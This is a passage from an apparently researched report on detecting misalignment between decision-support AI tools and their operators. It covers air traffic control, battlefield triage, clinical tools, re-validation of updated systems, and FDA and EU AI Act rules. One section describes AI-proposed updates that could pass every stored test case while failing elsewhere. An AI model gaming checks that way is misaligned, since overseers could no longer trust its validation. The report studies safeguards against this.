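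RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, after more than four years without one. A test for any change in the data raised an alarm at every check from the start, so it would not have helped the department decide when to act. Other evidence suggests that the plan became inadequate. Differences in workload between zones grew by about 18% from 2016 to 2017. A new plan in 2019 reduced the imbalance by 43% and cut response times to high-priority calls by 5.8%.

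These results are encouraging, but they come from past data in one city. Nobody knows exactly when the old plan became inadequate, so the evidence cannot confirm June 2016 as the right date. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers also let the alternative plan divide a beat between zones, which a real plan could not do. The department may therefore have been unable to close some of the estimated gap, although the 20% tolerance makes this less of a concern.

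### What RADAR assumes about preferences

RADAR needs the right list of goals. If the Atlanta planners had also cared about keeping neighbourhoods together, a formula containing only response time, workload and a general preference for compact zones could have scored a plan as better even though they would have rejected it. The method estimates the weight on each goal in the formula but cannot discover a missing goal, such as the calls to the next sector in the earlier air traffic example.

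RADAR also assumes that the original decision was optimal for the person who made it. If a department keeps an old boundary out of habit or because of a political compromise, RADAR treats that boundary as evidence of what the department wanted. With a recommendation tool, the decision in force may reflect the priorities of the developer or the manager who configured the tool, which may differ from the operator's.

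Even a sincere choice may not show exactly how an operator weighs one goal against another. Suppose a control centre has a rule to avoid calls to the next sector, and under the old traffic the rule added 3 miles to a route and saved two calls. The rule was worthwhile only if avoiding a call was worth at least 1.5 extra miles. Under the new traffic, avoiding one call adds 2 miles. If avoiding a call is worth 1.5 miles, the rule now wastes half a mile, but if it is worth 2 miles or more, the rule wastes nothing. If the centre can tolerate wasting a quarter of a mile, its choice of rule doesn't show whether the rule is still good enough.

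The uncertainty is about the controllers' preferences, so more traffic data would not help. Zheng and colleagues call such cases indeterminate and recommend obtaining more information about preferences. They also warn that the absence of an alarm does not prove that a decision is still adequate, because it may also result from unclear preferences or too little data.

RADAR's most important assumption for detecting misalignment is that preferences stay fixed. It estimates the trade-off once and reuses that estimate at every later check so that the results are comparable. This suits a control centre whose traffic grows while its priorities stay the same. Extra separation causes much more delay in busy traffic, so a margin chosen in quiet traffic could become a poor choice as traffic grows. RADAR could in principle detect that change.

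However, if the centre decides after a near miss that it wants wider margins, RADAR will keep evaluating the old setting against the old priorities. As long as the traffic stays the same, it won't raise an alarm, even though controllers disagree with the tool every day. Detecting that change requires new evidence of what the controllers want, either from their choices or from asking them.

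## Can a tool adapt to its operator's preferences during use?

If a control centre wants its tool to leave 9 miles between aircraft, the simplest way to adapt the tool is to change a setting. But many preferences don't fit into a setting. A controller may want fewer calls only on busy nights, and a medic may never have thought about how much a patient's guilt should count. Researchers have tried measuring such priorities in advance and learning them from operators' corrections. Others plan for operators to ignore some advice, or build tools that help with a decision without proposing an answer.

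### Measuring priorities in advance

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment on AI for battlefield triage, where a medic decides whom to treat first. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision (Turek, 2024, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*). Its researchers want to know whether medics delegate more readily to a system that shares their priorities.

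In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four attributes of medics: how much they consider a patient's moral responsibility for the situation, favour their own unit, protect their own safety, and search for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they have. The medics answered short scenarios that have no single right answer.

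Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method for matching a language model's recommendations to the medic's preferences. The model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a separate formula selects the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's own scores. Suppose a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The model might rate treating the thief first at 0.2 for moral merit and treating the other person first at 0.9. The formula would then select the person who intervened for a medic who scores 0.8 on moral merit, because 0.9 is closer to 0.8 than 0.2 is, and the thief for a medic who scores 0.3.

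The alignment score measures how closely the system's decisions match the medic's. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) represents each attribute as a probability distribution, because a medic may favour their own unit in one scenario and not in the next. It compares the medic's distribution with the system's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance described earlier. Lower values mean a closer match. In a simplified case where a medic favours their own unit in 80% of choices, the divergence is 0.01 for a system that does so in 70%, 0.07 for one at 50% and 0.28 for one at 20%. The divergence compares overall tendencies, so a system could match the medic's 80% while favouring the unit in different cases from the medic.

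McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each participant completed the assessment and then rated their trust in several systems: one steered towards a profile like their own, another towards a very different profile, and an unsteered baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems matched a single attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, 85% of their choices were for the aligned system.

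These results are compatible, because a forced choice shows which system a person prefers but not by how much. One medic might rate the two systems 3.1 and 3.0, and another 4.6 and 4.5. Both would choose the aligned system, but most of the variation in the ratings would come from one medic being more trusting than the other. A forced choice also doesn't show how many medics would rather decide for themselves, as some participants in the chatbot experiment did when they refused every adviser.

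Simulated triage leaves several questions open. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced an earlier set of triage scenarios designed to test one attribute at a time, but real casualties differ in many ways at once. McVay and colleagues report that medics' scores also predicted their behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. This is encouraging, but the exercise was still a simulation. British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 and told medics only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI, so that opinions about AI could not influence their choices. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, does not include results.

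An operator may also be willing to delegate without having good reason to. Herrmann and colleagues argue that delegation should depend on a system's accuracy and the actions available to it as well as on its values. A system whose priorities match a medic's will still recommend the wrong patient if it misjudges who is bleeding internally, and scenarios without a right answer cannot reveal that error.

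### Learning from corrections

A tool in daily use can learn from what operators do with its advice. In the earlier air traffic example, option A added 4 miles and needed two calls to the next sector, while option B added 7 miles and needed none. If avoiding a call is worth w miles to the controller, A costs 4 + 2w and B costs 7. Suppose the tool considers weights of 0, 2 and 4 equally likely and assumes that controllers usually, but not always, choose the cheaper option:

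P(controller chooses B) = 1 / (1 + exp(7 − (4 + 2w)))

The tool recommends A and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate after the controller responds:

| Weight on a call | Before | Controller rejects A for B | Controller accepts A | Controller accepts A, but accepts half of all advice unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | 33% | 3% | 78% | 46% |
| 2 miles | 33% | 41% | 22% | 30% |
| 4 miles | 33% | 56% | <1% | 24% |

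One rejection is very strong evidence that the controller minds calls. An acceptance is strong evidence only if the controller read the advice, so a tool that doesn't account for acceptance out of habit will become too confident. An edit can be more informative than a rejection or an acceptance. A controller who changes a 15-degree turn to 20 degrees probably prefers 20 degrees to both 15 and 25, which puts a lower and an upper limit on the preferred margin.

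A tool can also learn where operators deviate without learning why. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021), Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied Alibaba warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. Workers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Other times they were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions precisely.

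The researchers trained a model to predict when workers would probably switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. This is good evidence that anticipating overrides can help. But most of the switching remained, and the experiment does not show that the new instructions were closer to what the workers wanted. Workers who switch boxes to save effort have a different goal from a company that wants to save space.

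Some systems turn corrections into written rules. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that helps organise a university seminar series by emailing speakers and assigning dates. When a user edits a plan or an email, a language model summarises the edit and uses the summary when making later plans. When a speaker asks for something that no rule covers, such as presenting by video, the system stops and asks the user, then turns the answer into a new rule that the user can read, change or delete.

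Ten people used the system on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. Their average self-rated reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it send emails without approval also rose, from about 3 to 4.3, but did not change significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant said they would want to check those emails because they usually fall outside the plan and the rules.

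The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from people getting used to the software. Two organisers later used the system for three real events while keeping the right to approve every action. One of them found that more simulation was needed because "real life is super complex."

Written rules are easier to inspect than numerical weights, but a single correction does not show how widely a rule should apply. In the paper's main example, an organiser lets a rising-star professor speak by video, and the system then applies the same permission to a PhD student. The organiser may have intended that, or may have made an exception because the professor was hard to get.

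### Planning for advice that operators ignore

A tool with the right goal can still give harmful advice if it assumes that operators will follow all of it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows why this matters when one decision affects the next. The best plan may begin with a step that helps only if the operator also follows the later advice.

Their numerical example fits a doctor who is considering an unfamiliar treatment. On a convenient scale, the usual treatment is worth 50 points. The new one is worth 55 if the doctor also follows the tool's advice on how to continue it, but −45 if the doctor falls back on old habits halfway through. A doctor who follows each piece of advice half the time gets these results:

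| What the doctor does | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the usual treatment | 50% | 50 |
| Starts the new treatment and continues it as advised | 25% | 55 |
| Starts the new treatment and then reverts to habit | 25% | −45 |

The average is 27.5, far below the 50 points the doctor would have scored without the tool. Even a doctor who follows 90% of the advice averages only 45.5. The tool should recommend the new treatment only to a doctor who follows more than 95% of the advice, and the usual treatment to everyone else.

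In general, if θ is the share of advice the operator follows, the tool should plan for this mixture:

actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × old habit

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice under this model never does worse than the old habit. If θ is uncertain, the tool can guard against the worst case by planning for the lowest plausible value. The benefit of accounting for θ depends on what operators do when they ignore the tool. In a simulated drug-dosing problem, a tool that ignored θ lost up to 6.5% of the achievable result when the doctor's habit was always to give a low dose, but almost nothing when the habit was always to give a high one.

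The adjustment makes no difference to one-off decisions. If a controller rejects a turn and the conflict ends there, the best turn is still the best advice. The basic model assumes that operators are equally likely to reject good and bad advice, but the Allegheny call workers were somewhat more likely to reject bad advice. The tool also does not learn the operator's goals. If the doctor avoids the new treatment because patients dislike its side effects, the tool will plan around the refusals but still score the outcome by its own measure.

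A tool that silently replaces its best advice with something the operator is more likely to follow also withholds information. In the doctor's case, the tool could instead present both steps together and warn that starting without continuing is worse than not starting.

### Supporting the decision without proposing an answer

A tool that proposes no answer leaves the weighing of goals to the operator. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport after an engine failure, a passenger's suspected heart attack, and the closure of their destination.

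All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with weather, runways and fuel on arrival. One group had no AI help beyond that. Another received up to three recommended airports when the emergency began. A third group received no recommendations but had hints throughout the flight, with possible problems such as a wet runway marked in yellow or red. The last group had hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

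The airport closure tested whether pilots would notice a factor the system did not account for. Hamburg had closed, and the system's top recommendation was nearby Hanover. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the system had no traffic data.

| AI support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
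| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI is statistically significant, so the evidence that recommendations narrowed the pilots' thinking is stronger than the evidence that hints avoid the problem. Hints also contain judgements. For example, the system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, which made some pilots lean towards Hanover even though they considered the wet runways safe.

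Leaving out recommendations did not slow the pilots down. After the engine failure, pilots with only hints decided 99 seconds faster on average than those without AI, and pilots with only recommendations decided 85 seconds faster. Pilots with both were 119 seconds faster, perhaps because they had already formed a plan that the recommendation could confirm. In the airport closure, which was not urgent, decision times did not differ significantly.

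Pilots who received recommendations could also adapt the tool directly by editing the criteria behind them. Some removed or relaxed criteria until their favourite airport appeared, then took the result as confirmation. A tool that adapts too easily loses its value as a second opinion. One pilot could not get the system to recommend the airport they preferred and reconsidered the choice.

The study was small, and each pilot worked without a co-pilot. Hints may also suit pilots better than they suit less experienced operators, because pilots already know which information matters. An air traffic controller has less time to use hints, although the display of blocked headings works similarly.

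### Too little data about each person

A personal profile needs many choices from the same person. If a medic favours their own unit in 7 of 10 scenarios, the true share could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. With 28 of 40, the range is still 55% to 82%. Cohn and colleagues estimated they needed 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario. They asked fewer and used a statistical method to smooth the answers into a distribution, but smoothing does not add information about the medic. MAHALO's personal advice for air traffic controllers had the same weakness.

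Daily use produces more data, but much of it is uninformative. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when the advice matches what the operator would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether the operator followed it. A tool can start from the average preferences of similar operators and adjust as it collects data on its own operator. This works well for typical operators, but someone with unusual priorities will get advice suited to the group until they have corrected it many times.

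### Preferences that change with the situation or the tool

Operators may not follow their stated preferences when they face an actual decision. Before their experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked four pilots where they would land if a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The pilots said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, because they preferred to stay in Europe. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 other pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. A tool set to the first four pilots' stated preferences would have recommended an airport that almost none of the others chose.

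An operator's behaviour can change while their priorities stay the same. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible. The medic may begin with patients who have good chances of survival and turn to more critical ones once enough lives are safe. It would be a mistake to treat this change as a new preference, so a tool must account for the situation as well as the choice.

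The tool can also influence the choices it learns from. Suppose controllers would choose a separation of 9 miles on their own, but the tool proposes 7. They accept 7 in 80% of cases because it is good enough, and change it to 9 in the rest. The average separation is then 7.4 miles, and a tool that treated this as the controllers' preference would underestimate the margin they want by 1.6 miles. Collecting some choices before operators see the advice reduces this problem.

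Influence is not always harmful. One DoubleAgents user said the simulation raised problems that "forced me to think about how I would handle that." The system partly shaped the user's new rules, but they were probably better informed than the old ones.

### Mistakes that a tool learns as preferences

A learning tool can't easily distinguish a preference from an error. If the controller rejected option A because of a storm missing from the tool's data, the calculation above would wrongly indicate that the controller dislikes calls, and the tool would then recommend longer routes in good weather. Similarly, the car parts merchants' overrides lowered profits on average, so an algorithm trained to imitate all of them would have repeated the costly ones.

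Accepted recommendations can also mislead a tool. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations accepted Hanover without thinking about traffic. A system that learned from those decisions would have recommended Hanover with more confidence while still lacking the traffic data it needed.

Asking the operator for a reason helps to separate these cases, as does showing them the same case again later without time pressure. A tool can also wait for a pattern across several similar cases before changing its advice. This protects against isolated mistakes but not against a habit that many operators share, and it makes the tool slower to adapt to a real change.

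### When the operator should not prevail

Some preferences should not shape the advice at all. *ALIGN* (2025) shows a language model deciding which of two injured people to treat first, a thief or the person who tried to stop the thief. Without steering, the model chose the thief because the thief's injuries were worse. When the researchers prompted it to value moral desert, it chose the other person. The model is then aligned with a medic who holds that view, but the thief may die as a result. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another, so a military tool should not learn to put a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded enemy.

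The case against adapting to a medic's preferences is weaker when injuries are equally serious. Dstl asked medics whether they would favour someone from a similar military background when injuries were comparable. There is then no medical reason to treat one patient first, and following the medic's preference does not leave a more urgent patient waiting. But patients and the armed forces may object to a tool with built-in favouritism.

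An organisation can allow adaptation within limits that the operator cannot change. For example, it could let controllers choose any margin from 6 to 12 miles and let the tool learn each controller's usual choice, but the tool should never learn to propose 4 miles, however often controllers override it. Some functions should have no adjustable range. For instance, a cockpit collision-avoidance system should not learn to recommend gentler climbs because a pilot dislikes steep ones.

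## When must a tool be validated again, and how is that done?

A tool that learns from its operators gradually diverges from the version its developers tested. Re-validation means repeating the tests after the tool, its surroundings or its purpose has changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that re-validation may be necessary even if nobody has modified the software.

### What should trigger a new test

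| Trigger | Example | What the new test should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A year has passed since the last test | Does the old result hold for recent cases? |
| Alarm | Predicted risks no longer match outcomes | What changed, and does it affect the advice? |
| Changed model | The vendor retrains the model | Is the new version good enough for every group of cases? |
| Changed surroundings | A hospital buys new scanners | Do the inputs still mean the same thing? |
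| Changed purpose | A control centre wants wider margins | Does the tool's goal match the new aim? |

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends reassessing a tool in proportion to the change. If a hospital moves an alert to another part of the screen, it should check that staff still notice the alert but does not need to test the predictions again.

Scheduled tests can catch changes that nobody reports. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time of year, an annual test will find it after six months on average, so scheduled tests can't replace alarms.

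A change in a tool's purpose is easy to miss. In Australia, vendors sold AI scribes as software that summarises clinical notes. Users told the country's medical device regulator, the TGA, that the scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not mentioned, according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. The TGA concluded that such scribes are medical devices and need approval before sale. Testing how accurately a scribe summarises a consultation does not show how good its diagnoses are.

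The control centre that wants wider margins after a near miss is a harder case, because no alarm will prompt it to test the tool again. The centre has to treat its change of policy as a change to the tool, so whoever sets the policy must tell whoever is responsible for the tool.

### From an alarm to a new release

The immediate decision is whether to restrict the tool or suspend it. In the intensive care tool described earlier, predictions near 20% stayed accurate, but outcomes predicted at 80% came to occur only about 65% of the time. A hospital that discovered this could keep using the tool for decisions at the 20% threshold and stop using it to allocate scarce treatment. Restricting the tool preserves some of its benefit, but only if staff know where it is still reliable. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable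 or when its performance falls outside limits set in advance.

Staff then need to find the cause. If nurses have started entering vital signs later, the hospital may need to repair the data feed or adjust the model to the delay. If doctors have changed what they want from the alerts, retraining the model on the same outcomes will not help.

The next step is a silent test, in which the repaired tool runs on live cases and logs output that decision-makers don't see. Staff then compare the output with what happened, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes. A silent test can find problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a stored record may contain a blood result from 8:00 that did not reach the ward until 10:30, too late for the tool to use.

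Silent testing is also a good way to look for misalignment, because operators choose without seeing the advice. A control centre could log the turn the new version would have recommended next to the turn the controller chose. Because controllers are not always consistent, the centre would still have to ask them afterwards which turn they prefer.

A silent test works less well if the old version stays on the screen, because its advice influences both the operators' choices and the outcomes. It also can't show how operators will respond to the new version. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* therefore recommends a pilot that examines things like alert routing and the reasons for overrides, followed by a study that uses a comparison group to measure the effect on patients.

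The organisation should write down its criteria before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to emphasise whichever measures came out well. Researchers have not settled what the criteria should be. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists as a priority for future research the question of which metrics should trigger action.

Releasing a new version in stages limits the harm from faults that the tests missed, but it is less useful for finding rare faults. If the new version fails seriously in one case in 1,000, a pilot of 300 cases has only a 26% chance of including a serious failure.

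Finally, the organisation needs a fallback. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends version control and the ability to suspend an update or restore the previous version. However, Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that restoring an old configuration cannot undo what a system has already done in the outside world. The old version may also no longer suit the new conditions. In that case the fallback is to work without the tool, which operators can do safely only if they have stayed in practice.

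### Testing on what will change

A new test can mislead if its cases are too similar to the training data. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues measured this with software that locates people underground, in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026). Ore in the rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field, so a phone's magnetic sensor can help identify where someone is in a mine. They trained models in an old German silver mine to identify which stretch of tunnel, about 25 metres long, a person was in and which way the person was walking, with 95 possible answers.

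They trained 112 configurations of the model under three test designs. Precision here is the share of a model's predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over all locations:

| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone not used in training | 0.797 |
| A person and a phone not used in training | 0.532 |

When the researchers compared the results for each configuration, testing on a random sample overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person with a new phone. This happened in large part because the software reads the sensor in overlapping windows of up to 14 seconds. Two consecutive windows can share 699 of their 700 readings, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test. A hospital would make the same mistake if it put one scan of a patient in the training data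 and another in the test.

The random split was also a poor basis for choosing a model. After models with a deliberately weak input were excluded, a configuration's rank on the random split did not correlate with its rank with a new phone or person. Adding information about the phone's tilt improved results on the random split, but with the most informative kinds of magnetic data, it worsened results for new phones and people. A developer who re-validated with a random split could therefore approve an update that made the tool perform worse in use.

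Platte and colleagues returned to the mine after 34 months with a newer phone, carried by the person whose recordings they had kept out of training. They could reach only 42 of the 95 locations. They had trained the models 299 times, and 95% of the trained models had a precision above 0.39 at those locations, compared with 0.024 for guessing. The models performed much worse than before but still provided useful information.

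The researchers use this near-worst result, instead of the average, to decide whether to release a model. Suppose a training procedure produces a model with a precision of 0.9 four times out of five and a useless one otherwise. The average precision is 0.72, but someone who receives one trained model has a 20% chance of getting a useless one. The researchers would reject this procedure because more than 5% of its models are no better than guessing.

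The figure of 0.41 comes from one mine and combines a new person with a new phone, so other tools may show a smaller gap. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, cite a speech test for Parkinson's disease whose AUROC fell from 0.889 on a random split to 0.821 and 0.784 on two unseen clinical datasets. Testers should therefore hold out whatever will differ in use, including the operators if the tool learns preferences. A developer who tunes a tool to the choices of 20 controllers should test it on different controllers.

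### Judging a tool by the standard for trainees

In January 2025, Carvell and colleagues gave their adapted examination for air traffic control trainees to two experimental programs. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes. After changes to Hawk, they tested it again in August 2025:

| Program and test | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
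|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | Safety, controlling, planning, coordination |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The safety grades show what human assessors can add to a count of violations. The assessors reported no loss of separation for either program, so a count alone would have given both a perfect score. But they also noted six times when Hawk failed to ensure separation, meaning that the aircraft stayed apart but a slow pilot or a change in the wind could have brought them too close.

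The developers also used the written comments to correct a fault in Hawk. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to the altitude agreed with the next sector. The developers changed its logic, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed altitude. However, the August test seems to have used the same three exercises, and the developers had already read the comments on Hawk's first attempt. New exercises would show more clearly how much Hawk had improved in general.

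Assessors do not always agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 half-hour recordings, some of trainees and some of AI programs. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The instructors were about as consistent when grading AI as when grading people. One instructor's opinion is informative but noisy, so there is good reason to have a separate assessor review several reports.

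Operators can also object to behaviour that developers admire. The US defence research agency DARPA built an AI pilot that beat a human in simulated dogfights. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the researcher Josh Wallin explains that when the agency put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board, many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers led the pilots to switch it off. Wallin recommends involving operators early in development instead of waiting for the final tests.

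The examination tests trainees against a shared professional standard, so a developer could not use it to learn whether a particular controller prefers 7 miles or 9. It also excludes radio communication and human factors.

### Why approved updates can add up to harm

An organisation can check every update properly and still end up with a worse tool. One reason is that approval rules usually tolerate a small loss, because no test can prove two versions equally good. If each version is allowed to be 1 percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten approved updates could lower accuracy by 10 points. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline bio-creep. In its simulations, it occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the overall error rate.

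A tool's goal can drift in the same way. Five updates that each cut the advised separation by 0.3 miles would reduce it from 9 miles to 7.5, although a controller might not object to any one of them. Lonkar proposes comparing each new version's important capabilities with those of a fixed reference version as well as the current one, so that every small loss counts towards the same limit.

The risk of a chance error also grows with each update tested, as it does with repeated monitoring checks. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

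A third problem arises when developers reuse the test cases. They learn from each result and may adjust the tool until it does well on those cases without improving elsewhere. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives an extreme example of a program that would pass every time because it makes the right decision in every stored test case, even though it makes the wrong one everywhere else.

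### Limiting error over a tool's lifetime

Sun and colleagues developed a method that addresses all three problems. They applied it to AI systems that analyse data, including one that decides whether a new version of a drug delivers the active substance to the body in the same way as the original. They wanted at most a 5% chance that this system would declare two non-equivalent products equivalent.

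Developers, or the AI itself, can propose any update. The method then has four steps:

1. Freeze the new version so that nobody can adjust it during the test.
2. Simulate new studies in which the products are not equivalent, under many different conditions.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the rate of false claims in each condition.
4. Release the version only if every limit is at most 4.52%.

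The confidence required in step 3 rises with each update. If δ is the total permitted chance of ever approving a bad version, update number r receives the share

δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

These shares add up to δ no matter how many updates there are. Sun and colleagues set δ at 0.5% and reserved part of it for checking the reference analysis. They chose the 4.52% limit so that the overall chance of a false claim stays within 5%, even with the 0.5% chance that a bad version has been approved.

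The same idea could apply to a recommendation tool. Suppose an organisation allows a 5% lifetime chance of approving a version that fails seriously in more than 1% of cases. If the tests produce no failures, each update needs this many new test cases:

| Update | Permitted chance of a wrong approval | New cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 350 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 490 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 810 |
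| 100th | 0.0003% | 1,260 |

A single test at the usual 5% level needs about 300 cases, and testing the hundredth update takes about four times as many. That is easy in a simulator but may be hard for a hospital that has to wait for new patients and their outcomes.

Sun and colleagues compared approval methods in 20 runs of ten updates each, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing the updates. They also tested a system that decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature. The table shows how many runs released at least one version with an error rate above 5%:

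| Approval method | Drug comparison | Product launch |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 60% |
| Approve if the system finds more true effects | 100% | 95% |
| Reuse the same test cases | 20% | 0% |
| New cases and a lifetime limit | 0% | 0% |

The systems still improved under the lifetime limit. The final versions had 82% and 96% of the power (the ability to detect true effects) that an ideal approver would have achieved. A method that could choose only from options listed in advance also kept errors below 5%, but it achieved just 52% and 80%. Reusing the test cases worked well for product launches because every harmful update happened to fail in a condition the cases covered.

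The guarantee applies only to the conditions that the researchers simulated, so they also tested the approved drug-comparison systems under 690 other conditions. The error rate exceeded 5% in at most 24 of them, reaching 5.8%. All of these involved two datasets that the researchers had not used for validation, in which volunteers' chances of dropping out depended on their response to the drug. The excess is small, but it came from a mechanism that the validation conditions lacked, like the calls to the next sector in the air traffic example.

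Varying the test conditions at random helps, but only with conditions that the testers have thought to vary. The original tests used studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. Four of the proposed updates would have left the analysis unchanged at those sizes but raised the error rate at others. Tests with randomly chosen sizes caught them.

Re-validation is also harder when the data change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier methods for controlling errors across a series of approvals assume that the data always come from the same distribution. An approval based on last year's patients may not hold for this year's, even if the organisation has controlled the error rate carefully.

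### A full cycle in aviation

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, has been through the cycle of monitoring, diagnosis, repair and release. It follows fixed rules and does not learn, but it does recommend actions to pilots within seconds. In version 7.0, one advisory required pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but the spoken message, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", did not include a direction. Monitoring of flights in Europe showed that some pilots instead climbed or descended faster, towards the other aircraft.

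The problem was that pilots misunderstood the advice. The forecast was right and the pilots also wanted to avoid a collision, so better predictions or a new goal would not have helped. Version 7.1 changed the message to "Level off, level off" and replaced several target rates with one simple instruction.

The new version also changed how TCAS responds when pilots do not follow its advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. The old logic could reverse its advice during an encounter, but could fail to do so when the aircraft were both climbing or both descending at nearly the same altitude. Version 7.1 detects when an aircraft is not following its advisory and can reverse the advice to the other aircraft.

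Standards bodies published the specification for version 7.1 in 2008, and the EU required existing airliners to have it by December 2015, thirteen years after the collision. Aviation has good records of what operators do and strong authority to require repairs, but safely changing a system shared by aircraft around the world still took a long time. Logic tests that assumed pilots would respond correctly could not have found the fault in the wording.

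### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval for some changes in advance. It proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022, and it issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and their possible effects. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one. Sun and colleagues suggest that their method could support such plans.

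The FDA's work on performance in daily use is less advanced. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices after release, including how to detect and respond to drift, but the request created no new duties. US law also exempts some software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which leaves more of the responsibility with hospitals.

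The EU's AI Act has more explicit duties for systems it classes as high-risk:

- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to monitor it, and to suspend it and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a serious kind of risk.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.
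- Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes a change of intended purpose. Changes to a learning system that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count.

The Act became law in August 2024. Under its original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so organisations need to check which date applies to their system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes applying the law by including doctors' overrides in the monitoring under Article 72.

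The Act leaves most AI in aviation to aviation law and excludes systems used only for military purposes. EU rules already require air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their systems and to define how they will monitor the result. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 as a non-binding consultation.

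In the US, a January 2023 defence directive requires new tests when developers change an autonomous weapon system, to check that its safety features still work. The directive does not cover a tool that only advises a medic. The Pentagon issued a broader manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems in December 2024. But Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, said the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updates. He expects some updates to take hours or days and suggests training people in military units to test them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

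### What organisations do in practice

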